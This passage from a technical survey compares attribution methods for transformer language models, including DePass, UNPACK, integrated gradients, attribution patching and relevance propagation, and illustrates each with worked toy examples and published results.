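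These fractions are an approximation. A token that makes up half of a vector gets credit for half of the vector's contribution, even if that contribution came entirely from the other half.

Leaving the MLP outputs untraced is a larger omission. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, write ALTI-Logit's result, apart from biases, as

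logit = Σ token scores + Σ MLP terms

In the two-token example used to illustrate DePass, A would score 0, B would score 3 and the MLP would keep 7, so most of the logit would not be attributed to the prompt. Real models contain similar cases. The paper that introduced ALTI-Logit describes a late-layer neuron that favours singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", as in "William described this movie". The neuron's output depends on "this", but ALTI-Logit attributes none of that output to the word. The paper recommends using ALTI-Logit alongside other methods for debugging, not as a definitive explanation.

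Information Flow Routes starts from the last residual vector and works backward, keeping only the connections whose importance exceeds a chosen threshold. Each vector y in the network is a sum of incoming vectors z_j. The importance of z_j depends on how close it is to y:

proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by their total gives the shares.

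Suppose the vectors (8, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 2) add up to (5, 2), and the target logit is the first entry. They contribute 8, −3 and 0 to the logit, but their proximities to the sum are 2, 0 and 2. The method therefore gives half the credit to (8, 0) and half to (0, 2), which had no effect on the target logit. It gives none to (−3, 0), which lowered it. The formula doesn't include the target, so "Paris" and "known" would get identical explanations. These scores are better for mapping where information travels than for explaining why the model chose one word over another.

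The threshold also affects components unequally. Information Flow Routes splits attention by head and source position but treats each MLP as a single block, so MLPs generally score higher than heads. Ferrando and Voita suggest that users could set separate thresholds, but they did not try this.

UNPACK works backward from the target logit. When credit reaches an MLP, UNPACK divides it among the neurons, and then among the earlier components that supplied each neuron's input. When credit reaches an attention head, UNPACK divides it among the source positions. It then passes a third to the components that built the key, a third to those that built the query and a third to those that built the value. It avoids the M² terms by splitting the key while keeping the query whole, and the query while keeping the key whole. (Some forms of relevance propagation also credit queries and keys, but they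 need a backward pass.)

In the routing example, all 9 points go first to the head's connection with B. Of these, 3 then go to Q for the query and 6 to B for its key and value. Nothing in the model determines the query's one-third share. The score of 3 looks reasonable here because setting q to 0 would lower the logit by 4. But if q were 0.1, the logit would be 5.55 and Q would score 1.85, although setting q to 0 would then lower the logit by only 0.55. Chen and colleagues tested other settings of their method but report no results with different weights for the three branches.

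Chen and colleagues also had to choose how to divide a head's credit among source positions. Attention weights alone are a poor guide, because heads often put a large weight on the marker at the start of the text while copying almost nothing from it. When they divided credit by the weights alone, this marker was the top-scoring token in 32% of 50 name-task prompts. UNPACK instead measures how far the information copied from each position points in the same direction as the layer's whole attention output, and with this rule the marker was never the top-scoring token.

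UNPACK uses the target's direction only in the first step. Further back, it uses the direction of each component's own output, so a token can get credit for a part of that output that did not contribute to the target.

### Contribution and causal effect

A component or token can contribute to the sum without being necessary. In the redundancy example, both the proportional rule and the softmax assign half of the output to each of x1 and x2, although removing either one alone changes nothing. In the routing example, Q is necessary but does not contribute to the sum. Measuring how often contribution and causal effect differ in real models requires interventions.

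Chen and colleagues tested Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored how strongly each component influenced the inputs of later attention heads or MLPs, then subtracted the component's output from those inputs and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Within a layer, the scores and the drop in prediction performance had average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

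This is strong agreement, but the researchers picked five components per layer spread across the range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. The scores also measure single links between components and do not depend on the one-third split or on carrying credit back through many layers, so the result does not validate those parts of UNPACK.

Chen and colleagues tested the longer traces on the name task in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had identified the task's circuit by path patching, which replaces the signal from one component to another with its value on a different prompt and measures the effect. Chen and colleagues checked three of the circuit's links over 100 prompts. For each link, the expected kind of head appeared on the route where path patching had placed it in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of 3 or better.

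These rankings left out the heads in layer 0, the model's first layer. Including them lowered the expected heads in the rankings. For example, the heads that attend to the previous token dropped from third to seventh among the heads feeding the keys of the heads that rely on them.

Layer 0 ranked so high because its components get credit whether or not the task is present. Chen and colleagues measured this using control prompts with three different names, which left no repeated name to suppress. They counted how often each component still appeared among those feeding the same heads. Components from the known circuit appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often than on the original prompts in layers 2 to 6, and about 15 points less often in layers 7 and 8. The strongest components outside the circuit dropped by at most 19 points in any layer, and in layer 0 hardly anything changed.

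Ferrando and Voita had found a similar pattern with Information Flow Routes. Some heads appeared in almost every route for the name task even though path patching had not placed them in the circuit. These heads disappeared from the routes when the researchers looked at the difference between the original and control prompts. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied both methods to multilingual models, notes that Information Flow Routes tends to find larger circuits with more generic components.

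### Checking credit against a matched prompt

These results suggest a check for any one-pass attribution to components. The user writes a control prompt that keeps the original's length, grammar and topic but removes the task, then decomposes both prompts from the same starting point. For "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the control could replace the second "Bob" with "Carol". Components that get the same credit on both prompts are more likely to serve a general function. If a component's credit falls sharply on the control, it is likely to be part of the task's mechanism, and an intervention can test whether the model depends on it.

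Comparing amounts of credit is better than counting how often a head appears. On the control prompts, one suppressing head's share of the credit reaching the copying heads fell by 59%, but the head appeared only 9 percentage points less often.

The check can also miss important components. Path patching had placed two layer-0 heads in the name circuit because they detect repeated tokens. One of them supplied 11% of the credit reaching the suppressing heads on the original prompts and 15% on the controls, so the check would have classified it as generic.

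A control is useful only if it removes the task. In another test of GPT-2 small, the model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The original researchers used controls in which the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important in these controls as in the original prompts, which makes sense because the model still has to avoid ending the war in 1700. When they used years ending in 00 instead, the heads that path patching had linked to the comparison became less important.

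Even 00 may not be a clean control, since the model could make the comparison whether or not it rules anything out. Chen and colleagues treat this task as having no suitable matched prompt, and instead removed the layer-0 components from the rankings. The best-ranked member of every group of components that path patching had identified was then in the top four, up from around tenth for most groups.

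Removing layer 0 makes the expected links easier to see, but it assumes that the layer contains nothing specific to the task, which was false for the name circuit. Judging a group by its best member is also lenient. Path patching had identified six heads that feed one of the MLPs, and these heads ranked from 2nd to 31st among 60 components.

Many everyday prompts have no obvious control either. If a model invents a date while summarising a report, it is unclear how to rewrite the report to remove only the cause of the invented date. A one-pass decomposition can still show what contributed to the logit for that date, but finding out which parts the output depended on requires removing or replacing them.

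## Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

One backward pass computes the gradient, which is the target's rate of change with respect to each entry of every token's embedding. The gradient includes every path from a token to the output, including those through the attention weights and normalisation divisors that DePass freezes, so it can detect a token that affects the output only by changing attention weights. But it measures the effect of very small changes to an embedding, and people who ask for an explanation usually want to know what a whole word contributed.

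### From a gradient to one score per token

Let F be the target, x_t the embedding of token t, and g_t the gradient of F with respect to x_t. The gradient is a vector with as many entries as the embedding. Gradient saliency takes its length:

saliency of token t = ‖g_t‖ = √(Σ_i g_{t,i}²)

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) interpret this number geometrically in *Jacobian Scopes*. Moving the embedding by a small distance ε changes the target by at most about ε‖g_t‖, and a move along the gradient achieves that maximum. Saliency is never negative, so it does not distinguish tokens that support the target from those that oppose it.

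Input×gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

score of token t = Σ_i x_{t,i} g_{t,i}

In a linear model, the gradient entries are the model's coefficients, so these scores are the exact terms of the sum, but in a deep network they are only an approximation.

Some researchers, including Liu and colleagues, use the length of the vector of products instead of its sum. This can change how tokens rank. If a token's embedding is (2, 1) and its gradient is (1, −2), the products are 2 and −2. Their sum is 0, but the length of the vector is 2.83, and the saliency is 2.24. A token that the sum treats as irrelevant may therefore rank first under another measure.

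### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x' to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

To apply this to a prompt, the user first fixes the target, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Next comes the baseline, which needs one vector for each position. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings for text, though in a translation model they kept the start and end markers unchanged. The user then chooses a number of steps m and replaces the integral with an average:

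IG_i ≈ (x_i − x'_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂F/∂x_i (x' + (k/m)(x − x')), for k = 1 to m

Finally, the user sums the results over the entries of each token's embedding to get one signed score per token. With a zero baseline and a single step, the formula reduces to input×gradient.

The scores satisfy completeness, and the proof is short. As α grows, the input moves along the path, and by the chain rule the target changes at the rate

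dF/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the target on the left and the sum of the scores on the right:

F(x) − F(x') = Σ_i IG_i

This holds for any continuous target that has a gradient along the path, even if the gradient is undefined at isolated points such as the kink of a ReLU. It no longer holds if the user reduces each token's vector to its length.

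Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic. The user runs the model on the baseline and the real input, then compares the difference in the target with the sum of the scores. If the gap is too large, the user can increase the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the two values within 5% of each other, but they used 100 to 1,000 for the translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

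With only a few steps, integrated gradients can miss almost all of the change in the target. Suppose the target jumps from 0 to 1 between α = 0.501 and α = 0.502 and is flat elsewhere. With 20 steps, no point falls inside the jump, so the scores add up to 0 instead of 1. If one of the 20 points did fall inside, the scores would add up to 50. The check catches both errors. It can miss errors on individual tokens that cancel in the total, so doubling m and comparing each token's score is also worthwhile.

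Checking that scores add up to the right total is useless if the method forces them to. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides a token's probability among a model's layers and credits each step with the observed change in probability instead of a gradient, so the layer scores add up exactly with any number of steps. If a user rescaled token scores to match the observed change at each step, their total would also be right after a single step, however rough the division among tokens.

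### The toy models

In the routing example, the slope of the logit with respect to q is 10 · ln 9 · w(1 − w), where w is the attention weight on B. At q = 1 the weight is 0.9, so input×gradient gives Q a score of 1 × 10 × 2.197 × 0.09 = 1.98. Integrating this slope over q alone, from 0 to 1, gives 9 − 5 = 4, which is how much the logit would fall without Q. The step formula approaches this value slowly, giving 1.98 with one step, 3.05 with two, 3.82 with ten and 3.91 with 20. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each interval gives 4.001 with ten steps.

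The score of 4 depends on keeping B's value at 10 throughout. If B's value also starts at zero, Q scores 1.68 and B scores 7.32, because B's value is small on the early part of the path and Q therefore has little effect on the output there.

In the redundancy example, f stays at 1 when either input changes slightly, so both gradients are 0. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), f rises until both inputs reach 0.5 and then stays flat. The gradient for each input is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.5.

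| | Routing: score of Q | Redundancy: score of each input |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when this part alone goes to zero | 4 | 0 |
| DePass | 0 | 0.5 |
| Input×gradient | 1.98 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, only this part varies | 4 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, everything starts at zero | 1.68 | 0.5 |

The last two rows measure different things. When only one part varies, completeness means that its score equals the effect of removing it. When all the parts vary together, the method divides the effect of removing all of them among the parts, so a part's score may differ from the effect of removing it alone.

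### Errors and their direction

Saturation makes plain gradients too small. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. In the routing example, strengthening the query makes the problem worse. At q = 3 the logit is 9.99 and removing Q would lower it by almost 5, but input×gradient assigns Q only 0.09.

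Where the function is steep, input×gradient can overstate the input's contribution instead. The function ReLU(x − 2) equals 1 at x = 3, where its slope is also 1, so input×gradient gives a score of 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the correct total in all of these cases.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, so they can be too high or too low. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, yet its slope ranges from −9 to 11. A network with many nonlinear layers can have similar ripples. SmoothGrad, a method from computer vision, reduces the noise by averaging gradients over many copies of the input, each with small random changes. Integration also averages out the ripples if it uses enough steps.

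One problem with integrated gradients is that the scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), x1 and x2 each score 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1. Both results are valid because each explains a different change. But a variable that equals its baseline value always scores 0, because the formula multiplies by the difference between them. This bias toward zero is easy to overlook when the baseline consists of real tokens, some of which may also appear in the prompt.

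In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) encountered this problem inside BERT's layers. One of their baselines for attention gave every position the embedding of the token under study. This forced that token's own score to be 0, so they estimated it separately. They then multiplied the scores for a layer's attention and MLP parts and checked whether the product agreed with the scores for the whole layer. The attention baseline affected the agreement most, while the MLP baseline made little difference. Such agreement shows that a method is self-consistent, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

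A path can also run through a region where nothing changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use the function

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

with the input (0, 0) and the baseline (−1, −1). Along the path, the number inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2 and never becomes positive, so every gradient is 0 and both inputs score 0. But the inputs can affect the output, since moving to (2.1, 0) raises it to 0.1.

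The example is correct, but it doesn't show an error in the integration. Integrated gradients explains the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Here the output is 0 at both ends of the path, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 0. Pramanik and colleagues also describe smooth functions whose gradients are tiny all along the path. The same reasoning applies to them, because the total change in output is also tiny. The example does show that a score of 0 doesn't prove a token could not matter.

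Their remedy, HETA, combines three quantities for each token:

score = M · (β · S + γ · D)

M measures how much information flows through attention from the token to the position of the prediction. S measures the curvature of the target's log-probability, using its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). D measures how much masking the token changes the next-token distribution. The weights β and γ were both 0.5 in the experiments.

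The curvature term does not solve the problem in Pramanik and colleagues' own example, because the second derivatives of a flat function are also 0. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the slope at an input of −4 is 0.0180 and the curvature is 0.0177, so the curvature is hardly more informative than the slope. Curvature is more useful where the slope is zero but the function bends. HETA outperformed integrated gradients in their tests, but it also masks each token and reruns the model, so the result does not show that second derivatives alone are an improvement.

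The last problem is specific to text. Halfway along the path, every token has half its embedding, which matches no word. Liu and colleagues examined the effect on Llama 3.2 1B, using a text in which the model's prediction of "liberal" depended on the word "Columbia". Saliency at the real input highlighted "Columbia", while integrated gradients gave much more weight to tokens near the beginning.

They then plotted the gradients at separate points on the path. Near the baseline, at α of about 0.01, influence was concentrated on the first few positions and fell roughly exponentially after them. This resembles an attention sink, the large weight that many attention heads put on the start of a text. Gradients near the baseline were also large, so they dominated the average. In the middle of the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. The scores resembled those for the real text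 only near α = 1.

Normalisation probably contributes to the large gradients. When all the embeddings shrink, the divisor shrinks too, so the same small change to an embedding moves the normalised vector further. How badly this distorts the final scores may depend on how each token's values are reduced to one number. Liu and colleagues used the length of each token's vector, so large entries with opposite signs did not cancel as they would in a sum. Despite this distortion, integrated gradients did best of all the methods they compared when Gemma 3 4B translated from German.

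### What defenders reply, and other remedies

The main argument for integrated gradients is that it follows from reasonable requirements, called axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred this argument to testing the scores by deleting pixels and measuring the drop in the output. Deleting a pixel leaves an unnatural image, so the output may drop only because the model wasn't trained on such images.

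One of the axioms behind integrated gradients is implementation invariance, which requires a method to give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. DePass violates it. Suppose a network adds 4 from token A to 3 from token B to get a sum s. If s passes through a direct connection, DePass assigns the tokens 4 and 3. If s passes through two neurons that compute ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), which always equals s, DePass assigns them 5.12 and 1.88. Integrated gradients gives 4 and 3 both times because gradients depend only on the function. Rules that modify the backward pass can also violate the axiom. The violation matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer, since the implementation is part of that question.

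Another axiom, linearity, requires the scores for a weighted sum of targets to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores, so users can again find the scores for a logit difference by subtraction. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote, where each token's score should be the weighted sum of its scores in the separate models. Together with completeness and a score of 0 for inputs that never affect the function, these axioms lead to methods that integrate gradients along one path or average the results over several paths.

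Symmetry then selects the straight-line path. In the redundancy example, a path that raises x1 before x2 would give x1 all the credit, although the two inputs play identical roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also derives the method from other sets of axioms, and presents completeness as the property that gives meaning to a score's size and sign.

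These results show that integrated gradients is not an arbitrary choice, but they do not determine which baseline to use or whether a path through half-embeddings is sensible. Sarpong and Commey note that each derivation restricts in advance the kind of method it considers. Averaging over paths that switch inputs on one at a time gives Shapley values, which also treat symmetric inputs equally. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input, while integrated gradients assigns 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

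They also defend the all-zero baseline, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word even though it is not a valid input. This supports starting the path at zero, but it does not show that a modern language model behaves sensibly on the points between zero and the real text.

Liu and colleagues avoid the path altogether. Their method takes a single gradient at the real input, but lets the user choose what to explain through a vector v:

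score of token t = ‖∂(v · y)/∂x_t‖

Here y is the final vector before unembedding. If v is the "Paris" column of the unembedding matrix, the score is ordinary saliency for the "Paris" logit. Fisher Scope instead sets v to the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole next-token distribution. Temperature Scope sets v to the direction of y, which tracks how sharply peaked the distribution is.

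In tests that removed the top-scored tokens, one of these two variants beat the best older gradient method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Neither variant needs a target token, which helps when many continuations are acceptable, as in translation, but also means that neither can explain why a model chose "Paris" over "Rome".

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit on what users can infer from scores like these. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone. Both conditions hold for integrated gradients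 and for SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

The user wants to know how the output responds, for example whether it rises or falls, when one input x_j moves within a distance δ of its current value. The theorem assumes that x_j can vary continuously in this range and that the baseline puts some weight outside it. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes any such local behaviour, continued outside the range by simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

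Under these assumptions, the user cannot do better than random guessing from the score alone:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the user's lowest chance, over all models with the behaviour in question, of detecting it. Specificity is the user's lowest chance, over all models with the contrasting behaviour, of correctly ruling out the first behaviour. Guessing by coin toss gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

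An example with one input shows why. The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1. Model A outputs 2x. Model B rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2.1 at x = 0.9, then falls through 2 at x = 1. By completeness, the input scores 2 in both models. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of A by 0.2 and lowers the output of B by 0.1. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because the functions of the other inputs can be 0 everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both.

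The researchers also found failures outside the worst case. For simple functions of the form axⁿ − x with a random a, they proved that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope 25% to 50% of the time, given a suitable baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets, and found that integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to random.

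Despite the theorem, the scores still correctly divide the difference from the baseline, and a plain gradient reliably detects whether a sufficiently small change matters. A user who knows that the model is linear, or has some other restricted form, can infer more. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model on many changed inputs.

Their experiments did not include language models, and users of language models ask about deleting a word more often than about slightly changing its embedding. But the redundancy example shows that a complete score can mislead about deletion too. The theorem does not cover DePass because DePass's softmax shares are not linear, as the 5.12 and 1.88 above show, but this does not make its scores better predictors.

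*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on them in different orders. The proof was checked in the program Lean. This limit matters most to people who draw conclusions about data from a model they might have trained differently, and less to people explaining one fixed language model.

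### Attribution patching

Gradients can also score components inside the model. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt but replace an internal activation a with its value a' from another prompt. The effect is the resulting change in the target, F(a') − F(a). Testing thousands of components this way takes thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

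estimated effect = (a' − a) · ∂F/∂a

Apart from the sign, this is input×gradient with a real activation as the baseline, and it has the same errors. In the routing example, replacing q = 1 with q = 0 changes the logit by −4, but the estimate is −1.98. In the opposite direction, the true effect is 4 and the estimate is 5.49, because the slope is steepest at q = 0.

Both kinds of error occur in real models. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimated effects of connections between components correlated weakly with the actual effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. *AtP\** (2024) found that attribution patching missed many important components, especially queries and keys. It can miss these because the gradient of a softmax is close to 0 when the softmax already puts nearly all its weight on one position.

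*AtP\** fixes this by recomputing the attention weights with the new query or key, then using gradients only for the rest of the model. In the routing example, the resulting estimate is exact. Removing Q lowers the weight on B from 0.9 to 0.5, and the logit's gradient with respect to that weight is 10, so the estimated change in the logit is −0.4 × 10 = −4.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a correction for curvature, which requires one extra product with the Hessian H:

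estimated effect = δ · ∂F/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a' − a

For the change from q = 1 to q = 0, this improves the estimate from −1.98 to −3.72. It leaves the estimate unchanged in the other direction, because the curvature is 0 at q = 0, and in the redundancy example, because f is flat around the input.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on where researchers take the gradient. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that gradients halfway between the two activations give a close estimate. If the experiment uses every pair of prompts in both directions, the error of ordinary attribution patching is about twice as large as the midpoint error and has the opposite sign. In the routing example, the two ordinary estimates average 3.74 in size, which is 0.26 too low, and the midpoint estimate is 4.12, which is 0.12 too high.

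Integrated gradients extends this idea by averaging gradients over several points between the two sets of activations. If only one activation varied, the integral would equal its patching effect exactly, but a single patched run would give the same answer with less compute. Moving all the activations together saves compute over patching each one separately. The scores then divide the total effect among the activations, so two redundant components would each receive part of it. This may be an advantage for finding a circuit, since plain gradients would miss both components.

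Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that the straight path still wastes steps. For one connection in GPT-2's name task, the gradient was close to 0 on the first and last fifths of the path. These flat stretches should contribute little to the integral, although the paper treats them as a source of unfaithful scores. The more serious problem is that, with only five steps, few points fall where the target changes.

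The method chooses each step by following the gradient that brings the model's output closer to its output with the replacement activation. It found more faithful circuits than earlier gradient methods did, with the largest improvement, 17.7%, on one of six datasets. However, the method multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the activations even though the path bends, so its scores need not add up to the total effect.

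The accuracy of these estimates can vary between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one model, π0.5, the estimates had no significant correlation with the actual effects (r = 0.09). Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the actual effect was negative. Before relying on a ranking, users can patch a sample of components and measure the actual effects. The sample can include some low-scoring components, because checking only the top of the list would not reveal components whose effects the gradient underestimated.

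## Relevance propagation, a decomposition computed by a backward pass

Relevance propagation uses a backward pass to divide the target's value among the inputs. This makes it a decomposition, like DePass, although most implementations compute it with gradients. Researchers introduced the best-known version, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for image classifiers in 2015. LRP starts with the logit at the output and works back one layer at a time, dividing each number's share of the logit, called its relevance, among the numbers that produced it.

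### Rules for each part of a transformer

In a linear layer, z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

If two inputs contribute 4 and 3 to an output of 7, and that output has a relevance of 14, the inputs receive 8 and 6. Some relevance also goes to the bias b_j, so the token scores can add up to less than the logit. Arras and colleagues point out that the code can be tested by setting all biases to zero, because the scores should then add up to the logit. *Revisiting LRP*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, identifies another loss of relevance in earlier versions for transformers, which assign none to the encoding of token positions.

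An activation function has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through it unchanged.

For normalisation, the rule treats the divisor as a constant. The true gradient would be useless here because doubling a vector doesn't change its normalised version. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) note that a tangent at the actual input would leave about 99% of the relevance in a constant term that belongs to no input.

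Attention multiplies weights by values. The simplest rule, from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. This freezes attention, as DePass does, so Q scores zero in the routing example under both methods.

### Turning a gradient into a relevance score

Arras and colleagues proved in February 2025 that ordinary input×gradient returns all of these scores if the software first "detaches" certain quantities, which keeps their values but makes the backward pass treat them as constants.

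Linear layers need no change. Suppose the relevance of each output is its value times its gradient, R_j = z_j g_j. By the chain rule, the gradient of an input is g_i = Σ_j w_ij g_j, so

x_i g_i = Σ_j x_i w_ij g_j = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

which is the linear rule without the bias. For an activation function φ, the software rewrites the output as

φ(z) = z · [φ(z)/z]

and detaches the part in brackets. The output is the same, but its slope is now φ(z)/z. A GELU neuron with an input of 1 gets a slope of 0.84 instead of its true slope of 1.08, and input×gradient passes on exactly the relevance that arrived. Detaching the normalisation divisors and attention weights completes the method.

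The 2022 paper had already proposed detaching parts of the model, and others had used the approach since. Arras and colleagues supplied the full set of proofs. The approach still requires editing the code of each model architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids this by going through the graph of operations that the software records during the forward pass and applying a relevance rule at each operation.

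### The same scores, forward or backward

Detaching fixes the coefficients of the computation, and the logit is then a linear function of the embeddings. To see this, join the residual vectors at all positions into one long vector x. Each layer multiplies x by a matrix M built from the original attention weights, divisors and neuron ratios φ(z)/z. Without biases,

logit = wᵀ M_L ⋯ M_2 M_1 x

where w contains the target's unembedding vector at the last position and zeros elsewhere. If e_m contains only token m's embedding, the vectors e_m add up to x, and

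score of token m = wᵀ M_L ⋯ M_2 M_1 e_m

A forward decomposition multiplies from the right, carrying each e_m through the layers and applying w at the end, while relevance propagation multiplies from the left, carrying w back to the embeddings. The scores are identical because matrix multiplication is associative.

The two-token example confirms this. The target starts as (0, 1) at B's position, since the logit is the second entry. The neuron added the first entry to the second, so going back through it gives (1, 1). The head copied half of each token to B's position, where B's own vector was already present. The target is therefore (0.5, 0.5) at A and (1.5, 1.5) at B. Taking dot products with the embeddings gives

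A: (8, 0) · (0.5, 0.5) = 4

B: (2, 2) · (1.5, 1.5) = 6

These are the scores that the proportional rule gave in the forward direction.

The direction of the pass affects how much one run can explain. A single forward run works for every target, because only the unembedding vector changes between targets. A backward run computes a target at each layer that applies to anything added to the residual stream there, so one run covers every token, head and neuron.

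Achtibat and colleagues gave the model Phi-1.5 the text "The ice bear lives in the", which it continued with "Arctic", and then used a backward pass to search its neurons. One of the top neurons promoted words about cold places. When the researchers switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. This shows that changing both neurons together can steer the output, but not that the first was necessary for "Arctic".

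A logit difference counts as a single target. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used one to study wrong answers on standard benchmarks. They compared the first token that went wrong with an alternative that corrected the model's response, and found a suitable pair for 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Scoring the prompt took one backward pass. They also computed how much relevance each hidden state passed to each hidden state in the layer before, which makes every hidden state a separate target. They dropped the targets with little relevance and processed the rest in batches.

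### Which MLP rules allow the equality

Forward and backward scores agree only if each neuron's coefficient stays the same no matter how the residual stream is split. DecompX's rule, a line through the origin that Hong and colleagues call linear-weighted, meets this condition, and its backward counterpart is LRP. Oh and Schuler's tangent line also meets it, and its backward counterpart is input×gradient with only the attention weights and divisors detached.

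DePass's softmax does not meet the condition, so a word's score changes when its pieces are merged into a single part. The scores of other words can change too. When Hong and colleagues treated "Catalonia" as one part instead of two in "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the score of "continent" rose from 13.06 to 13.24. With fixed coefficients, it would have stayed the same. A backward pass with fixed coefficients therefore cannot reproduce DePass's scores, and test results for DePass do not automatically apply to LRP.

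Gated MLPs, which Llama and Qwen models use, require another choice. Each neuron computes φ(g) · u, where g and u are two different projections of its input. Replacing φ(g) by a line through the origin still leaves a product of two projections. To make it linear, one can hold φ(g) constant, hold u constant, or average the two results. Suppose g is 4 and u is 2, and a token contributes 3 to g and 1 to u. The token receives 50% of the neuron's output if φ(g) is constant, 75% if u is constant, and 62.5% if the two are averaged. Cascone and colleagues explored this same choice with their fraction λ. Forward and backward scores agree under any of these rules, as long as both use the same one.

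Fixed coefficients also make the scores easy to interpret. In a purely linear network, relevance equals the leave-one-out score (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*). With frozen attention, a token's score is therefore the amount the logit would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero and every coefficient kept its original value. Removing the token from the input would change the coefficients too.

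### AttnLRP and the missing relevance

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives credit to queries and keys by changing two rules. When two numbers are multiplied, each receives half of the product's relevance. Arras and colleagues implement this by detaching half of the product:

ab = ½ab + [½ab]

At the softmax, AttnLRP uses input×gradient. If z_i is the attention score for position i and a_i the resulting weight, then

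R(z_i) = z_i · (R(a_i) − a_i Σ_k R(a_k))

In the routing example, the whole logit of 9 comes from B's weight times its value, 0.9 × 10. Each factor receives 4.5. The softmax rule then passes 2.197 × (4.5 − 0.9 × 4.5) = 0.99 to B's attention score, where 2.197 is ln 9. That score is the product of Q's query and B's key, so the query and key each receive 0.49.

| Method | Q | B | Sum of token scores (logit = 9) |
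|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with frozen attention | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| AttnLRP | 0.49 | 4.99 | 5.49 |
| Input×gradient | 1.98 | 10.98 | 12.96 |

The missing 3.51 stays in the softmax, which received 4.5 and passed on only 0.99. Achtibat and colleagues argue that a softmax has a built-in bias, since it produces positive weights even when every score is zero. The tangent to the softmax at the actual scores splits B's weight of 0.9 into a part that depends on the score, 0.198, and a constant, 0.702. The constant absorbs 0.702/0.9 of the 4.5, which is 3.51.

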